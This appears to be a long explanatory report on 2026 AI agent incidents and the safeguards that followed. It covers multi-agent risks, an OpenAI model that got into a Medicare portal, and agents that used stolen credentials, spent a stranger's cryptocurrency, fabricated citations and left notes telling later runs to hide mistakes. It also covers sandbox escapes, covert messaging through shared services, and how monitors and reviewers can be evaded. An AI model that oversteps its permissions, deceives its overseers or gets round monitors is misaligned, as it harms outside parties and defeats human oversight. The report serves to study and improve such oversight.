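The Gradient Institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), deals with agents that cross organisational boundaries. It was commissioned by the Australian government's industry department and published on August 10, 2026. The report distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, called federated, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The third is the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

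At each tier, they consider four kinds of failure: miscoordination, the spread of errors or malicious instructions between agents, conflicting incentives, and damage to shared infrastructure. They also try to identify who could act on each risk, and for some risks they find nobody. This time they include agents that interact by accident because they share an environment, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI.

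A summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes a public experiment that illustrates the first tier. Several agents shared a file system. One asked another to use a contact list that didn't exist, and the second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

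For such cases, the department suggests that agents pass information in a fixed format instead of free text, and that operators save checkpoints to return to. It also suggests using a variety of models, so that the agents don't all share blind spots. This might make monitoring harder, because the collusion monitor in the auction simulations was much less accurate with a mixture of models than with copies of one.

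In the second tier, problems are also harder to detect. For example, two shops might have pricing agents that can see each other's prices. One raises the price of an item by $1 and the other does the same. Each agent learns that its rival matches increases instead of undercutting them, so both keep raising prices without ever exchanging a message. Detecting the pattern requires comparing both shops' records, which no single organisation in this tier holds. The report therefore proposes that members of a shared environment agree to pool monitoring data, with automatic brakes when prices or bids move together suspiciously.

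In the open tier, an organisation can either restrict its agent to a narrow task with few permissions or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs registers of identity and reputation, which aren't yet widely established. Without them, one agent can pose as several agents and vouch for itself, much as Mythos 5 did with its invented identities in AISI's test.

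The report by Reid and colleagues is mostly analysis. They describe it as a distillation of existing work, supplemented by consultation with people in industry. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how groups fail, and they note that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last. The phantom contact list was observed in an experiment, but an organisation can't judge from a single episode how common such failures are. The pricing example has long-studied counterparts in human markets. The proposal for agents that form trusted groups on the open internet is the most speculative part, because most of what it needs hasn't been built.

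### The Medicare breach

Both Gradient reports are mainly about agents dealing with other agents. In the published incidents, however, many of the outsiders affected were only running a website or server. One was Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia visited a Medicare statistics site, where anyone can download summary figures without logging in. The model exploited a weakness in the site's public interface and reached areas that the government says weren't public. It reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account.

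OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the model did in the Medicare portal. OpenAI says it accessed summary statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Neither side has found evidence that the model accessed anyone's personal records.

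OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia on September 10, 84 days after the breach and roughly 26 days after discovering it, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman didn't mention the breach.

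The government then added further delays. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and called it "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but concedes it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

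OpenAI found the breach in its training and evaluation records, so it probably didn't involve a customer's agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) also refers to a research model. But a journalist or policy analyst might routinely give an agent such a task. There was no hacking exercise, so the model couldn't have mistaken the site for its assigned target, as Anthropic's models apparently did.

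### OpenAI's other published cases

In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing when its models misbehave. Before that, it disclosed incidents irregularly, and outsiders sometimes reported them first. OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks when its agents used the German wiki as a message board, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. As Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, the framework is voluntary, so the company still decides what to publish.

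By October 16 its list had 19 cases. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI typically didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The table shows where ten of the cases arose.

| What the agents did | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Left notes telling later runs to disregard their normal constraints | Training |
| Left notes telling later runs to conceal mistakes | Training |
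| Used exposed credentials without permission, then invented earnings figures for a California county | Training or testing |
| Uploaded a file to serve as the source for a made-up citation | Training or testing |
| Exchanged progress reports and requests for help through the package store | Training or testing |
| Shared files through public websites when told to use only local ones | Training or testing |
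| Got past access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website | Probably training or testing |
| Got into an organisation's internal systems while looking up public data, and changed them | Probably training or testing |
| Paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency | Testing |
| Tried to submit fraudulent reports while grading another model | Testing |

OpenAI published the first six cases in September and said they all occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The hospital case probably did too, since an automated grader was scoring the agent's work. It is less clear whether the case of the changed internal systems did. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which suggests that such incidents were happening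 there.

None of the ten clearly involves a customer's agent. This doesn't show that customers' agents behave well, because OpenAI made its discoveries largely by searching its own training and test records after the Hugging Face attack.

Several of the tasks were ordinary research jobs in which the agent met an obstacle and went around it, much as agents do in hacking tests. The agents' reasoning was similar too. The agent that downloaded the hospital data asked itself several times whether this was ethical and went ahead. The agent that spent the cryptocurrency, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, had found the wallet's details in public. It questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

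This is fairly good evidence that agents will overstep their limits even when their task doesn't involve hacking. It is weaker evidence about released products, because agents in training or testing are usually scored. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct, so the model may have had an incentive to break in.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Better evidence about real work comes from OpenAI's internal deployment of a model that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model repeatedly tried to escape sandboxes and get around restrictions in ways its users wouldn't have wanted, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. OpenAI paused internal use of the model to build new safeguards.

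In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI for the pause and for describing the problem in detail, but argues that better safeguards don't address the underlying fault, which is that the model will circumvent its instructions to finish a task.

One of the new safeguards was a monitor that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately, though it covers only one agent at a time. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Scientific American that monitoring whole sequences should be standard and that he was surprised OpenAI hadn't done it before.

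METR had examined the same kind of use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers agents the companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests and on published research.

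METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

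The conclusion is a judgement about what was plausible, and METR doesn't report that a rogue deployment occurred. The agents in the Hugging Face attack weren't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their runs, although it didn't know what they were doing. METR's assessment period ended about eight weeks before those agents' first known message, so the attack doesn't contradict its finding.

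METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the assessment the most rigorous independent one of its kind so far, but it depended heavily on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have left without the public finding out, provided it left before approving the release of its confidential information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, though they had no right to approve the final text. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These arrangements probably made the report milder, especially about individual companies.

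METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception. In one incident, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model crashed the server for its task and then tried to hack METR's own systems. METR built the list by looking for misconduct, so the 57% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary work.

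## Safeguards added since, and the evidence for them

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their agents' work and rebuilt parts of the environments the agents ran in. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never paused AI development over safety concerns until then. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have hacking abilities that its own safety policy classes as critical, so it would probably have needed stronger protections anyway.

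### What OpenAI changed

The table matches OpenAI's main safeguards with the failures they address.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of a container and took over the machine it ran on | Virtual machines around untrusted code | Required for high-risk work |
| Agents got around the network rules through the package store | Separate restrictions at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster | In place for some work; much of the rest still paused |
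| Agents left messages and stolen keys in a shared service | Removal of the store; isolation or replacement of other shared services | Store removed; other changes under way |
| No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Monitoring of actions and reasoning in training and tests | Required for the most capable models |
| Staff needed days to stop every copy of a model | A tool to halt a whole class of runs | In development |
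| Staff let a test continue after an alert | A pause unless staff can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | In use |

On July 19, agents used a kernel flaw to get out of a container. Within days of discovering the attack, OpenAI required every job in its research container service to run in a small virtual machine, where the same flaw would have given the agents only a simulated computer. This makes escapes harder but doesn't rule them out, as Dinaburg's test showed.

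OpenAI's rule against direct internet access had held in July, but the package store offered a way around it. High-risk jobs now face two separate sets of network restrictions, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from loosening its own restrictions. If each layer had a one in 100 chance of containing a usable hole, and the holes were independent, both layers would fail together one time in 10,000. But if both layers relied on the same mistaken assumption, such as that a package store only fetches packages, most of that benefit would be lost. Some high-risk jobs can still use a service that provides cached web pages. This exception needs especially careful checking because agents used OpenAI's central web cache to write to Hugging Face in May.

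Removing the store from the research container service ended the message board and cut agents off from anything earlier runs had left in it. OpenAI is still isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can contact.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

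OpenAI's plan lists unauthorised coordination between runs among the behaviours staff should escalate, but it doesn't describe a monitor that compares runs. This seems a serious omission, because about 700 of the company's agents had just attacked as a group.

Stopping the model behind the attack took several days. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used its family of models, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. It then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. A planned tool would let responders halt runs by workload, type of agent or test. Without something like it, an operator with tens of thousands of agents cannot realistically follow the NCSC's advice to be able to halt an agent immediately.

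Under the 30-minute rule, the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. At the Hugging Face attack's average pace of one action every 22 seconds, agents could take about 900 actions in that time, compared with about 80 in half an hour.

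However, the rule may not have applied in July, because OpenAI describes it as part of chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from ordinary security tools. The exception for false alarms could also become a loophole, since a responder might dismiss an alert about hacking because the agents are taking a hacking test. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training tasks, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

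*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a live case in which the human response took longer than detection. The monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have been in force yet.

### Anthropic's changes of August 2026

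Anthropic's models had mostly used connections that nobody knew were open. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which denies an action but lets the agent continue. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger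 sandboxes and has unreleased models try to break out of them, so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find.

A scan of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through Anthropic's sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though without compromising outside systems. Setup mistakes like those behind the summer's incidents were evidently still common enough to matter.

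Outside testers such as Irregular must now commit to a set of practices before testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, their sandboxes should have no internet access, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test. A live monitor should end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

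Some of the practices address particular incidents. Testers must confirm that a task is solvable, because models whose targets had gone offline went looking elsewhere. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". Anthropic's prompts had used a false description, which Mythos 5 took as evidence that the internet it found was simulated. An instruction would have applied whether or not the internet was real. Anthropic doesn't describe how it will check that partners follow these practices.

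### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

OpenAI claims that its existing safeguards would have made a large difference in July. After the incident, it created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model has the standing instructions and harness of ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. In the technical report, OpenAI also gives a similar result for Codex and calls the experiments preliminary.

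OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. Suppose models compromise infrastructure in 30% of runs without the production set-up, so a hundredfold drop brings the rate to 0.3%. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a tester would need about 1,000 runs without a compromise to show that the rate was no higher than that. At that rate, 20,000 runs would still include about 60 compromises, and one agent's discovery could help the others if they found a way to share it.

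OpenAI probably obtained the result with other models, because it had restricted access to the research model that carried out most of the attack. It also deliberately runs tests like ExploitGym without the production safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence about customers' agents than about the next hacking test. Instructions may also become less effective over a long run, as Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did within a few turns.

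The claim that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions also comes from preliminary experiments. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the attack, and an agent in a record can't respond to being blocked. A live agent can try again. If a reviewer denies 66% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's would have done with Mythos 5, and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is

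1 − 0.66⁵ ≈ 0.87.

In a limited number of reruns, Anthropic looked at what its models do after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was often blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the internal research model rarely continued. The calculation is therefore probably too pessimistic for simple retries, because a reviewer that blocks one version of an action is likely to block the next. Claude Code also asks the user to decide after three denials in a row. But a test on recorded actions can't show how models differ after a block.

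Third, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but a page helps only if responders act on it, which they failed to do in June.

### Why success on a known incident is weak evidence

It was sensible for OpenAI to improve its monitors with hindsight, but doing so makes the July attack an easy test. Suppose a monitor has only a 20% chance of catching a new attack early. If engineers try ten independent versions on the same recorded attack, there is an 89% chance that at least one will catch it early. They could then truthfully report that their monitor would have caught the attack, although it would still have only a 20% chance of catching the next one. OpenAI doesn't report choosing its monitor this way, but a success after such tuning would look the same as a success by a much better monitor.

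Anthropic's results show that a monitor can also miss the kind of case it is meant to catch. Anthropic says the blocking monitor it built after its four incidents reliably catches the behaviour seen in them. However, its offline monitor would have missed the most worrying of the four, the Mythos 5 incident, even though Anthropic designed it to catch such unusually reckless actions as well as sabotage.

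A more informative trial would fix the monitor's settings in advance. People who hadn't built the monitor would then stage unfamiliar kinds of misconduct among thousands of ordinary runs and count the missed cases, the false alarms and the minutes until someone paused the run.

Two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman, spent three weeks at OpenAI, starting on July 21, looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents, as they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' configuration and about a dozen staff, and they found a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. They examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026),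 OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability they identified that affects its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

METR (2026) reported in March that an earlier exercise at Anthropic had also revealed new vulnerabilities, though none that seriously undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Since outsiders found weaknesses at both companies, a developer's favourable test of its own monitoring deserves some scepticism until someone else has tried to defeat the monitoring.

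Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested the safeguards it added after July. Wijk and colleagues state that their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes and that they had not seen the company's report before it came out.

### Relying less on what models write

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their reasoning. OpenAI's reconstruction of what happened in July relies heavily on what the agents wrote down about their actions. The same monitor could do worse with a later model, even if that model misbehaves no more often.

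When a monitor catches a smaller share of misconduct, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that a run was safe. Suppose one run in 100 involves serious misconduct. If a monitor catches 90% of these, about one in 1,000 of the runs it passes still involves serious misconduct. If it catches only half, the figure is about one in 200. An operator who looked only at the number of alerts would see fewer of them and might think safety had improved.

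Reading an agent's reasoning is still worthwhile, because it has exposed most of the misconduct known so far. But operators shouldn't let an agent do anything that would be unacceptable if the monitor missed it, and they should retest the monitor with each new model. Network restrictions and limited credentials work the same way whatever an agent writes. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity may also depend less on written reasoning, but the company hasn't yet published their accuracy.

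Rein adds that the systems that record and display agents' activity need protection too. Current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from people and have left plenty of evidence behind. Rein wants developers to treat anything an agent produces as untrusted and to secure their logging tools as carefully as other critical systems, because even a monitor that works perfectly might otherwise be checking a record that an agent has altered.

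### Outside assessors

On September 9, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. METR appears not to have published any findings by early December.

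METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. It attributes the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

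The review relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it doesn't test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

Both companies have since agreed to let assessors work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts support it. The agents' habit of leaving messages began during training, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a test before release would never have covered it.

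In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and even this limited right can matter a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report on a high-access assessment, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal, so readers know that they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

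Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The October review suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic despite these ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make the company stop anything.

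On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither the Apollo pilot nor the Transluce pilot could have finished by early December.

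In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give such assessors the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessors may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

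### Voluntary deadlines and a proposed law

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

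Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill was still a proposal when the article appeared that summer.

Developers would also have to report certain events, including at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and a loss of control, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, yet OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it, because the agents were taking a structured test. The exemption would probably also cover the break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models.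 The draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

A reasonable argument for exempting tests is that developers might test less if they had to report every alarming result to the government. A narrower exemption could cover what happens inside the test environment but not harm to anyone outside it. Hugging Face wasn't taking part in OpenAI's test, and it had to discover the break-in itself.
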